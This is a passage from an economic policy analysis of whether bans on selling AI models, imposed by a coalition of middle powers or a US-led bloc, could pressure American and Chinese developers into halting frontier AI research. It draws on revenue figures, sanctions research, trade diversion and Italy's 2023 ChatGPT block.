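| Every country outside the United States | Anthropic | 33% | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| US-led coalition | MiniMax | 46% | 25% | 10% | 31% |
| Every market outside mainland China | MiniMax | 61% | 0% | 10% | 55% |

Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. An 8% loss would be about $6.5 billion a year, the amount Anthropic has recently added every six weeks. If every foreign market closed, Anthropic would lose $24 billion, and its annualised revenue would fall below July's level.

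Even the 8% estimate may be too high. Anthropic has at times wanted more computing power than cloud providers would supply (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). A developer short of chips can use the ones that served customers in Frankfurt to serve customers in Chicago, which raises the share of lost revenue it replaces well above a quarter.

OpenAI is harder to assess. Leaked accounts described in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, put its 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its operating loss at $20.92 billion, but these totals aren't broken down by country. Most ChatGPT users live outside the United States, though many pay little or nothing. In India, for example, OpenAI began giving away a year of its cheapest subscription in November 2025. If OpenAI had lost 21% of its 2025 revenue, as in the Larch example, its operating loss would have grown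 by about an eighth.

Google's parent, Alphabet, earned 51% of its $350 billion revenue abroad in 2024, and Microsoft earned 49% of its $282 billion abroad in the year to June 2025. Neither company reports its AI revenue separately. A ban on AI inside other products would in theory put Google Search and Microsoft Office at risk, but the companies could switch off the AI features in member states and keep selling the rest. Each made a profit of about $100 billion in those years, so both could keep funding AI research without selling any AI abroad.

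A US-led coalition could therefore cut off a much larger share of revenue for a firm like MiniMax than middle powers could for Anthropic. But the coalition wouldn't be more likely to succeed, because MiniMax relies on revenue from customers far less than Anthropic does.

### Who pays for the research

In the first half of 2026, MiniMax had $20.8 million left from its sales after paying the direct costs of serving customers. That was about 7% of the $296.9 million it spent on research. If MiniMax had lost every customer in the world, its investors would have had to provide only another $20.8 million to maintain that spending.

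Zhipu's customers covered about 12% of its research spending on the same measure. In 2024 the company spent about seven times its revenue on research, according to its prospectus. In July 2026 it raised about HK$31.4 billion (roughly $4 billion) by selling new shares, as 李 reports. That is enough to pay for more than six years of research at the rate of early 2026. Research costs will rise, but for now a foreign sales ban would hardly affect Zhipu's budget.

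American developers have relied on investors too. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Its revenue since commercial sales began in 2023 totaled $21.3 billion by then, less than a sixth of what investors had put in.

Governments can also help replace lost revenue. In January 2025 China set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan, enough to pay for about fourteen years of Zhipu's research at the current rate. The US government has less experience of subsidising AI developers directly, but the Pentagon already buys from them and could buy more if they lost their foreign customers.

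A large home market also protects a developer. Sales to Chinese customers sustained Huawei after it lost its foreign 5G business, and American customers supply two-thirds of Anthropic's revenue. A developer in a small non-member state would be far more vulnerable. If Larch's developer were based in Singapore, the coalition might account for nearly all its sales.

A ban would also put less pressure on developers that give their weights away, because they earn nothing from free downloads. MiniMax released its H3 video model for download on 31 July 2026. Within a month people had downloaded it more than 24 million times and published over 300 models based on it, according to company publicity in Caijing's *MiniMax B 端收入增7倍 公司半年收入达去年全年1.5倍* (2026). Similarly, American hosts such as Fireworks run Moonshot's Kimi K3 on servers in the United States, as Sacra notes. If the American market were closed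 to these models, the Chinese companies would lose some publicity and whatever large hosts pay them under licence, but little else.

### Where the loss would hurt

Investors fund research because they expect revenue from future customers. A market ban would reduce that expected revenue, so it may hurt foreign developers more by discouraging investment and lending than by cutting this year's sales.

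Anthropic is relying on future sales to meet its spending commitments. By early November 2026 it had signed contracts for computing power and data centres worth about $895.4 billion, according to Sacra, with half of that due before 2031. Its customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of sales that it had yet to deliver, about 1.5% of what Anthropic had committed to suppliers. Nearly 80% of its revenue depends on how much customers use the models, so revenue can fall as fast as it rose, but many of the supply contracts require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity.

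Anthropic owes $69.8 billion of this in the twelve months from the end of September 2026. At October's rate, its sales would cover that and leave about $10 billion for wages and other expenses. Losing 8% of sales would reduce the remainder to under $4 billion. If every foreign market closed, sales would fall about $14 billion short of what it owes, and Anthropic would have to draw on its reserves. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit, so it wouldn't go bankrupt quickly. But Franzen reports that missing some payments could put the company in default on other agreements too, and lenders tend to worry about that risk long before a default happens.

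Anthropic's shareholders could lose more than the company loses in annual sales. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May. If a permanent ban by the first middle powers cut that value by 8%, the same percentage as revenue, shareholders would lose about $77 billion, roughly twelve times the annual loss of sales. Investors might value the company lower still if they expected more countries to join.

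These figures assume that sales keep growing outside the coalition. If the AI boom were already faltering, a ban could make a data centre impossible to finance. In a boom, a new investor would probably cover the shortfall.

A ban might also speed up research slightly for a year or two. A developer that has to pay for its chips anyway will look for another use for the ones its lost customers were using, and the obvious use is training models. The ban would slow research only later, once the developer's backers refused to pay for the next data centre. Huawei's research budget rose after it lost customers and chips, which is a reason to worry about the early speed-up.

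### Italy and India

Two earlier bans show what a lost market has led technology companies to do.

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced an order for OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked Italian users and then negotiated. It published more about how it used personal data for training, gave Europeans a form to object to that use, and asked Italians to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, and the Garante welcomed the changes.

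Italy got a quick result for a market that produces only about 2% of world output. Pressure from elsewhere in the EU helped, since other regulators had begun asking the same questions and OpenAI could see that it might lose much more than Italy. But the main reason was surely that the demands were easy to meet. A few engineers could build the forms in a couple of weeks, and OpenAI's research carried on as before.

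On 29 June 2020, two weeks after a border clash with China killed 20 Indian soldiers, India banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps. TikTok had about 200 million users in India, more than in any other country outside China, and a source close to the management of ByteDance, its owner, put the possible loss at $6 billion. ByteDance eventually dismissed most of its Indian staff. Yet its worldwide revenue doubled in 2020 to $34.3 billion, and by 2024 it had reached about $155 billion.

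ByteDance could withstand the ban because India had supplied many users but little revenue. Its Indian revenue was only a few million dollars in the year to March 2019, and the $6 billion was mostly a guess about the future. A coalition that measures its power by users or population will misjudge it. India's population would make it the most important member the middle powers could recruit, but its spending on AI makes it much less important, at least for now.

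The American law on TikTok got ByteDance to sell, but the market at stake was far more valuable than the one foreign AI developers would lose, and the law did not limit what the company could develop.

A halt agreement requires much more than any of these. Larch's developer would have to stop training the models that its investors are paying for, and it can't satisfy the coalition alone, because its government has to sign. In principle, the developer could lobby its government to join. It would then regain its customers and save a lot of money on research, since its rivals would have to stop too. Some executives might privately welcome that, but investors who paid for exponential growth would not. A company that has lost 8% of its sales will more likely ask its government to threaten the coalition with tariffs.

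### The record of economic sanctions

The best-known count of how often economic pressure changes a government's policy is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), by Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and Oegg, which covers cases from the First World War onwards. They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. By that standard, sanctions succeeded in 34% of the 204 cases.

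| What the sanctions were for | Cases | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| A modest change of policy | 43 | 51% |
| A change of government or democratic reform | 80 | 31% |
| Ending a military adventure | 19 | 21% |
| Weakening a country's military | 29 | 31% |
| Another major change of policy | 33 | 30% |

A halt to frontier AI is a major change of policy, and a government that sees AI as a weapon would put it in the same category as weakening its military. The rate is about 30% for both categories.

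The political scientist Robert Pape thought such figures were far too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he reviewed the 40 cases counted as successes, out of 115, in an earlier edition and accepted only five, a success rate of about 4%. He argued that force or the threat of it had decided the outcome in 18 of the others, the target had never given in in eight, six were ordinary trade disputes, and three were too unclear to judge. Kimberly Elliott, one of the original researchers, replied that Pape was counting sanctions as successful only if they worked without any other kind of pressure, which governments seldom expect. Elliott's figure is the relevant one if a coalition uses the ban alongside other tools, but Pape's is closer if middle powers hope the ban will work by itself.

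Both counts may miss the easiest successes, because sanctions are often never imposed when a government gives way to the threat of them. Daniel Drezner made this point in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), and later datasets include threats for that reason. It fits Barrett's argument that a credible threat of trade restrictions never has to be carried out. This is less reassuring when the target is the United States or China, since neither would take a first threat from a group of middle powers very seriously.

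The historical success rates also probably overstate how well a market ban would work, for two reasons. First, most of the sanctions in these studies were imposed by large economies, above all the United States, on smaller ones, whereas here middle powers would be sanctioning larger economies. Second, the successful sanctions cost their targets around 3% of national output on average, about twice as much as the failures. If every foreign market closed to Anthropic, it would lose $24 billion, which is less than 0.1% of American output. Even if ten companies each lost that much, the total would be less than 1%. The loss of MiniMax's foreign sales would matter even less to the Chinese government.

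A market ban therefore mainly affects particular companies, and it affects their governments only to the extent that those companies have political influence. These companies have a lot of influence in the United States, but China's leaders have been willing to let large technology companies lose money for political ends, as in their crackdown on Alibaba and others from late 2020.

### When a decisive lead seems close

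These comparisons all assume that governments weigh lost sales against ordinary interests. Critics of the middle-powers plan object that American or Chinese leaders would accept almost any commercial loss if they expected superintelligence to give them a decisive advantage within two to five years.

Lost revenue is unlikely to deter a government that expects superintelligence to give it a large advantage. Suppose the government values that advantage at one year of American output, or about $30 trillion, and thinks staying outside the agreement raises its chance of getting it by one percentage point. That added chance is worth $300 billion, more than the revenue Anthropic would lose in twelve years with every foreign market closed. No plausible figures for replacement and leakage would close that gap. For the government to change course, it would have to doubt that the advantage is real or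 fear what the superintelligence might do to its own country.

The middle-powers proposal largely accepts this objection and considers it unlikely that a coalition would form early enough for economic pressure alone to suffice. Its agreement therefore escalates in pre-agreed steps, from stricter export controls to embargoes and finally to complete economic isolation. All members would take each step together so that no single one bears the retaliation. At the extreme, they would treat the most dangerous research as equivalent to an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. If time is short, the hope is that the harsher economic measures would slow the superpowers' programmes while middle powers prepare a military deterrent.

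That reply relies mostly on embargoes and force, and it's doubtful that many middle powers could credibly threaten the United States or China. It also implies that the market ban would have little effect late in the race. Anthropic spent about $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, its reserves and credit would last about two years even if it had no customers at home or abroad. A ban that cut its sales by 8% could not stop a training run planned for next spring. It might still discourage a lender from financing a data centre due to open in 2030, if the coalition closed its markets before the lender signed.

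## Where would excluded developers sell instead?

How much lost revenue a developer can replace depends on which countries stay outside the coalition and keep buying. Most of those countries are likely to be in six regions, though India and some others might join it. The table gives each region's rough share of the world's people and output, with some figures on AI use. Most of the AI use figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and from its second-quarter 2026 figures, reported in RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง UAE-สิงคโปร์นำ* (2026).

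| Region | People | Output | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 19% | 2% | DeepSeek use is two to four times as high as in other regions |
| Latin America | 8% | 6% | 26.5% of working-age Costa Ricans use AI; DeepSeek has 49% of the market in Cuba |
| South Asia | 24% | 4% | ChatGPT has about 100 million weekly users in India |
| South-East Asia | 9% | 4% | 64.3% of working-age people use AI in Singapore, 13.4% in Thailand |
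| The Gulf | 1% | 2% | 73.3% of working-age people use AI in the United Arab Emirates |
| Russia | 2% | 2% | DeepSeek has 43% of the market |

These regions have more than 60% of the world's people but only about a fifth of its economic output, so a developer could find many new users there without earning much from them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the Indian figure in February 2026. If one in twenty of OpenAI's Indian users paid for the cheapest plan, at about $4.50 a month, the company would earn $270 million a year, or 2% of its 2025 revenue. The Emirates and Singapore are rich and use more AI than anywhere else, but they have only about 17 million people in total.

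DeepSeek's market share is highest in countries that American companies do not serve or that limit foreign technology. Chinese developers would gain little new business in those countries after a US-led ban, because they already have much of the market there.

### What the counts leave out

Microsoft estimates AI use from data its software sends back, adjusted for each country's mix of devices and internet access. The estimate counts anyone who used a generative AI product during the period, whether once or every day, and does not measure payment. It would probably miss a farmer who gets advice from a service that runs on a Chinese model. Bright Simons of IMANI, a Ghanaian think tank, says in *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* that there is no "scientifically rigorous way" to tell whether DeepSeek is pulling ahead in Africa.

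*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) puts Hugging Face downloads of Chinese open language models at 1.15 billion by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American ones. These totals are grouped by where the developer is based, so they don't show where the users are. Any request for a model's files counts as a download, so automated software tests inflate the totals, while a company that saves one copy and serves a million customers from it counts once. About three-quarters of the downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, far smaller than Larch.

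The totals also vary widely by source. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that its models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months. Lambert and Brand had counted 942 million for Alibaba's Qwen family in more than two years. They track about 1,500 leading language models and filter out suspicious spikes in the older data.

Marketplaces show which models developers run. Chinese models produced 72.7% of the tokens from leading open models on OpenRouter in January 2026, according to Lambert and Brand. By mid-2026, according to 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, the six most popular models there were all Chinese, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was seventh. But OpenRouter attracts developers who compare providers. A bank that buys directly from OpenAI or through Microsoft doesn't appear in its figures.

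A developer's share of tokens can also be very different from its share of revenue. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 costs $4.40 per million output tokens and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs $50, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). If Chinese models supplied 70% of a market's tokens at $4.40 and American models supplied the rest at $50, the Chinese developers would receive 17% of the revenue. If the American models instead cost $25, the price Anthropic charges for its Opus models, the Chinese developers would receive 29%. Their share would be lower still where local hosts run the downloaded weights without paying the developer.

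### What the American and Chinese offers show about demand

Both superpowers are already competing for these markets. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete packages of American AI, including chips, data centres, models and applications. The administration chose the first 33 groups of companies in November 2026 and gives them priority in export reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. ("SI" is the administration's new abbreviation for AI.) Applications for specific projects abroad opened only on 30 November, according to 财联社's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026). Any federal help is conditional, as EconoTimes reports in *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen* (2026).

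It is therefore too early to credit the programme with many sales. The biggest recent deal is with Qatar, which may now buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of American chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Qatar might well have wanted the chips without the programme. In June, Winter-Levy and Tawil's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) had warned the administration against simply approving deals that companies would pursue anyway.

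American supply also comes with conditions that can change quickly. In the same month as the Qatar deal, the Commerce Department restricted chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and required licences for five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). According to Brookings, the June order against two of Anthropic's models shut out every user because the company couldn't check users' nationalities. A ministry in Jakarta that relied on one of them would have lost access overnight because of a decision unrelated to Indonesia.

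China competes mainly with low prices and free model weights. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes how wide use of Chinese models leads to improvements that attract more users. Huawei and other Chinese companies promote DeepSeek in Africa through partnerships and telecoms services. Alibaba has data centres in Malaysia, Thailand, Mexico and Dubai, and in September 2025 it announced its first in Brazil. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 founding members.

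Kazakhstan joined that body and also signed Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains. Many governments seem to want this kind of freedom to choose, but Washington may not allow it for long. In a draft letter to governments, the State Department calls Pax Silica incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter doesn't name China, and Brookings reads the wording as broad enough to cover independent projects by middle powers. It would surely also cover a halt agreement without the United States.

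Developers seem to choose models for practical reasons more than political ones. Sunflower, a Ugandan service, gives farmers weather forecasts and crop advice in more than 30 local languages. Its makers tested tools from Meta and Google before choosing Alibaba's Qwen, which met more of their needs, according to allAfrica's *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026). For newer work, they switched to Google's Gemma. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) explains that small Gemma models cost about as much to train as Qwen 3, but need less computing to run, fit on phones and can handle speech, which helps users who don't read well. Downloadable models also let developers keep their data on their own machines.

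Language matters elsewhere too. Thailand's share of AI users grew by 36% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, and Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) cites better local-language ability as a key reason for growth in Asia. If Larch were cheap and worked well in Thai, Thai companies would have reason to buy it even if they had no sympathy for its home government.

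### What exporters do when a market closes

Economists have measured how far exporters make up for a closed market by selling elsewhere, which is called trade diversion here. Bown and Crowley found in *Trade Deflection and Trade Depression* (2007) that when the United States put anti-dumping duties on a Japanese product, Japan's exports of it to the average third country rose by 5 to 7%. In *Sanctions and Export Deflection* (2017), Jamal Haidar found that Iranian exporters of goods other than oil redirected about two-thirds of the exports affected by sanctions to countries that had not imposed them, but at lower prices.

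Some countries profit when sanctions divert trade. India bought about 2% of its imported crude oil from Russia before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine and more than a third in 2023, much of it at a discount. Bryan Early calls such countries sanctions-busters, and in *Busted Sanctions* (2015) he found that American sanctions failed more often when other countries traded heavily with the target or gave it aid. The sanctions-busters that traded for profit were often American allies. The United Arab Emirates, for example, was a major route for trade with Iran while relying on the United States for its security. A halt coalition should therefore expect friendly trading hubs to keep buying Larch, and perhaps to resell it to members.

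Selling elsewhere should bring in less money for excluded AI developers than it does for oil exporters under an embargo. A barrel of oil that Europeans may not buy still exists, and its owner can cut the price until somebody else buys it. When a customer in Lisbon cancels a subscription to Larch, the developer gains nothing new to sell in Lagos, where Larch was already available. The exception is a developer short of chips, which can sell the freed capacity to other customers. If customers in poorer countries took all of that capacity but paid 30% of the old price, the developer would replace 30% of the lost revenue. A ban by middle powers would also push American and Chinese developers into the same markets at once, which would lower prices further.

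Customers who pay little can still help a developer improve its models. People have built more than 170,000 models on Qwen, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), and Alibaba can learn from that work without earning anything from it. Selling elsewhere might therefore do more to keep Larch's developer technically competitive than to restore its income.

### When too little of the market is left

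Excluded developers find it harder to shift their sales to other markets as more countries join the agreement. Suppose Larch's developer earns 25% of its revenue at home and 75% abroad. As before, it still receives 30% of the payments from closed markets, and it can raise its sales in the foreign markets that remain open by up to a fifth.

| Coalition's share of revenue | Cut off by the ban | Most it could win back | Final loss |
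|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 13% | 0% |
| 20% | 14% | 11% | 3% |
| 40% | 28% | 7% | 21% |
| 60% | 42% | 3% | 39% |
| 75% | 52.5% | 0% | 52.5% |

An excluded developer can make up all its lost sales elsewhere until the coalition accounts for about 17% of its revenue. After that, each new member takes away both the developer's existing customers there and a market where it could have sold more. The first members would therefore bear the burden of the ban for a while without hurting the developer at all. A middle-powers coalition that had just met its 20% threshold would account for only about 12% of Anthropic's revenue, so sales elsewhere might offset most or all of the ban's effect, especially as Anthropic could also sell more at home.

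If AI spending is proportional to economic output, adding every country in Africa would raise the coalition's share by only two or three percentage points. Their membership would matter more for other reasons, such as reducing the number of places where a developer could build data centres. The 25% of revenue assumed here to come from sales at home is low, since Anthropic earns about two-thirds of its revenue at home and MiniMax earns 39%.

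### What the coalition could offer

Approved models alone give little reason to join, because anyone can already download today's open-weight models. The coalition would have to add services that a download doesn't include, such as reliable hosting, security updates and help with local languages.

Language work would fit easily within the MIRI draft's limits. Training a model with 14 billion parameters on a billion tokens of Ugandan languages takes

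6 × (14 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ ≈ 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

which is less than a thousandth of the draft's cap on further training of older models. The harder part would be collecting a billion tokens in languages with little written text, and the coalition could pay for that.

Shared computing would be affordable too. At $2 an hour each, 10,000 H100 chips would cost about $175 million a year. By comparison, the EU and its member states have offered up to €10 billion for as many as seven AI "gigafactories", according to Brookings. A 10,000-chip cluster could greatly help developers like Sunflower's, but it would be of little use to Qatar, which can buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips from the United States. Offers of aid will probably work better in Africa and parts of Asia than in the Gulf.

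A treaty could also promise that no member would cut another off from approved models without a joint decision. After the events of June, many governments might value that promise more than a slightly better model. But by joining they would lose some choice, since they could no longer buy whatever Beijing and Washington offered. The coalition could reduce this loss by admitting small foreign models after inspection, so that Kazakhstan, for example, could still buy a translation model from China.

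### Can a frozen product compete?

Customers often accept a model that is slightly behind. Leading open models match the scores of the best closed ones two to five months later, according to 凤凰网, and can cost about a tenth as much in some uses. But open models are still improving. Hugging Face (2026) found in the spring that interest in a new open model lasts about six weeks on average, and that developers who stop improving their models tend to lose users quickly. The six-week figure measures attention on one website, and a working service can depend on the same model for much longer.

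A halt would leave the coalition's models years behind instead of months. In Microsoft's figures for the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-3.5, once the best free version of ChatGPT, scored 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100. A coalition that had halted at GPT-3.5 would soon have had little to offer Korean students, but a halt at GPT-5 could have satisfied them for much longer, at least on this exam, because no later model could score higher.

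A frozen model could therefore remain good enough for translation, crop advice and routine office work. It would fall behind sooner in software and science, where customers compete with people who have better tools. Open models already lag in science. In one test of scientific work, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 63%.

How long a customer would keep using the coalition's frozen model also depends on the cost of its mistakes. In a recent software test, GLM-5.3 solved 69% of tasks at $3.99 per task, while Claude Fable 5 solved 70% at $13.41. Suppose the frozen model matches GLM-5.3, and a later version of Larch solves 89% at Fable's price. Larch would cost $9.42 more per task and prevent 20 failures in every 100 tasks, so it would be worth buying only if a failure costs more than $47 to fix by hand. Many companies in Zurich would switch to Larch immediately, but a company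 in Kampala, where engineers earn much less, might keep the frozen model.

That advantage would disappear if Larch's developer cut its price, as Iranian exporters did when they needed new customers. GLM-5.3 was itself new and improving when it nearly matched Fable 5 at less than a third of the cost. If Larch also cost $3.99 a task, even the company in Kampala would save money by switching, and the coalition would have to increase its subsidies as the quality gap grew.

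## What would the coalition's own firms and consumers give up?

Companies inside the coalition could not legally buy Larch, no matter how good it became. The best evidence of what they would lose comes from American companies that already rely on Chinese models. On 20 November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives published a joint report on three of them: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor.

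### What the House committees found

The inquiry began in April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, and the committees added DoorDash in July. They collected documents, written answers and internal evaluation records, and all three companies briefed committee staff. The committees also held classified briefings and consulted American frontier developers, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security. Those developers compete with the Chinese models under investigation.

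The companies mostly used the models for routine work. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Airbnb has a Qwen assistant for guests and hosts and, IANS reports, a second Qwen model that summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

Companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. The committee chairmen conceded this in their July letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026). In the latest independent ranking the committees consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading repository, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use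 Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

Nobody can add up how much American companies would have to replace. Companies can download a model's weights without a contract with the developer, so no list of customers exists. Even DoorDash's count of 25 model families left out any that cost less than $5,000 to run.

The report's twelve recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, a standard for recording where models come from, an AI bill of materials and systematic testing of Chinese models. The committees would also bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Airbnb could still use Qwen to answer its guests under these limits.

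Republicans lead both committees, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). The committees' press release, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. The committees call their three cases "illustrative, not exhaustive", so they can't show how common such use is. Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) quotes Chinese analysts who consider the inquiry politically driven and expect it to raise costs for American companies and consumers. Both sides agree that Chinese models are good value. The committees' chairmen said that American developers offered nothing to match the Chinese models' combination of price, performance and flexibility.

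### How good are the substitutes?

Eleven days later Amazon released Ergo, an American open-weight model. The table compares it with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the French developer Mistral's Large 4, and the best closed American model on each test. The scores come from Amazon (2026), and Amazon ran every test itself except AutomationBench-AA.

| Test | Best closed American model | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Mistral Large 4 |
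|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks from Amazon's own business | 85 | 59 | 65 | 39 |
| DeepSWE (coding) | 75 | 78 | 74 | 59 |
| AutomationBench-AA (professional work) | 76 | 73 | 70 | 58 |
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | 91 | 89 | 86 | 87 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 70 | 36 | 21 | 3 |

On Amazon's own tasks, Ergo also cost less than Kimi, at $1.41 a task against $1.58, and took two-thirds as long. Amazon has an interest in these results. Ergo ranks fourth among open models on an outside index of agent tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026).

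If a US-led coalition barred Chinese models today, most of its companies could find a substitute at about the same price. They would lose some quality in coding and more in science, unless they paid for a closed model. A large company might be able to afford one. If Airbnb's assistant writes 500 tokens in each of its 80,000 daily exchanges, it produces 40 million tokens a day. At Amazon Ergo's price of $3 per million output tokens, reported in TMTPost's *亚马逊云科技发布开放权重模型Amazon Ergo，每百万输出token定价3美元* (2026), those answers would cost about $44,000 a year. At the $50 that Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5, they would cost $730,000. Airbnb's revenue in 2024 was $11.1 billion, so its guests would hardly notice the difference in their bills. A start-up that sells AI coding tools at a thin margin would have much more trouble affording a closed model.

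Members of a middle-powers coalition would give up far more than members of a US-led one, because they would lose the American models as well. Mistral Large 4 nearly matches the best models on one test of professional work, but it trails badly on software and fails almost every science task. Consumers would lose ChatGPT and Gemini along with DeepSeek, while most people in a US-led coalition would keep the chatbot they already use.

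### What open models save

In a working paper, *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that an open model reaches about 90% of the performance of closed models when it comes out, and costs 87% less to run. They estimate that average spending would fall by more than 70% if customers moved to open models wherever it made sense, which would save about $25 billion a year worldwide, according to MIT Sloan.

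That figure is based on the assumption that customers would switch whenever an open model scored at least as well and cost less. It also applies OpenRouter's prices and usage patterns to the whole AI market. Benchmarks may miss things that customers pay for, such as reliability and support, and many customers evidently prefer to pay more. Closed models had about 80% of use and 96% of revenue in the data, according to ITPro's *Open source AI models are cheaper than closed source competitors*. Customers therefore already forgo most of the $25 billion in possible savings, so a ban would not take it from them.

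The same shares give a rough idea of what a ban would cost. They imply that a token from a closed model cost six times as much as one from an open model. If a ban removed every open model and customers paid the average closed price instead, total spending would rise by 20%. The increase would be smaller if domestic open models stayed on the market. But the data come from 2025, before Chinese models took the top places on OpenRouter, and they leave out companies like Airbnb that run open models themselves.

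### Italy without ChatGPT

Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT in 2023 let economists measure what users lose when a popular model suddenly becomes unavailable. The regulator gave no warning and acted for privacy reasons, so the timing had nothing to do with the economy.

Kreitmeir and Raschky's April 2023 finding that programmers' output fell by about half is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it covers only software releases by users who listed an employer or other organisation. About 2.4% of these users published a release on a given day, and that share fell by 1.2 percentage points for two working days. The study's broader measures of output showed no significant change.

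*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) is a larger study that replaced that version. It follows more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain, and compares the four working days before the weekend of the block with the four after it. Any change in Italy that the other countries didn't share should be due to the block.

Overall output in Italy did not change significantly. Experienced programmers resolved somewhat fewer reported problems, though this result weakened once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. For two days, less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something each day. Project owners also accepted more of their changes. The researchers suspect that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing beginners down, but they can't rule out that it was simply a distraction.

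Italians also looked for ways around the block. On the first working day, the index of Google searches for VPNs was 52 points higher than the researchers estimate it would have been without the block. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to an anonymous network, rose by about 9% over the week.

The stock market reacted more strongly. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, rated companies by how much of their work ChatGPT could do, then compared Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. The more exposed Italian companies lost about 9% of their value relative to the less exposed ones over the four weeks ChatGPT was unavailable. Smaller and newer companies lost more, and the more exposed companies' shares did not rebound in the two months after ChatGPT returned.

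A month without a chatbot can't have cost companies that much profit. If a company is worth fifteen years of earnings, one month's earnings are about 0.6% of its value. Investors must have feared longer restrictions or reacted to something else. The Italian market as a whole did not move significantly, so some companies may have gained what others lost.

*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the research, focuses on financial analysts, and its abstract doesn't include the 9% figure. During the block, analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and forecasts became less accurate. The gap between buyers' and sellers' prices for shares also widened, which makes trading more expensive.

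These studies are a poor guide to a permanent ban in 2026. Italian programmers kept GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, and lost a chatbot that many had used for only a few months, whereas today's companies have models running inside their products. The studies do suggest that people adjust within days to losing one tool if others remain.

### A gap that widens every year

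Lawful models would stop improving under a halt agreement. Suppose an engineering company gives 100,000 tasks a year to a lawful model that solves 60% of them, and the company's staff fix each failure at a cost of $50. Larch starts out with the same success rate and price, but its developer halves its failure rate every year. The last column shows the fine needed to deter cheating, again assuming that inspectors catch one offender in ten each year.

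| Year | Larch's failures per 100 tasks | Yearly cost of obeying the ban | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | 20 | $1 million | $10 million |
| 2 | 10 | $1.5 million | $15 million |
| 3 | 5 | $1.75 million | $17.5 million |

What an honest company loses is exactly what a cheat gains, so compliance gets more expensive and smuggling more rewarding at the same rate.

The cost levels off in this example only because the company's tasks never change. In practice, better models can do work that older ones could hardly do. In Amazon's comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 69 on DeepSWE and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scores 71, but on Terminal-Bench Science GPT-5.5 scores 6 and GPT-6 Astra scores 68. A coalition that had halted at GPT-5.5 would have missed a gain of 2 points on the first test and 62 on the second, so its drug companies would notice the loss long before its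 accountants did.

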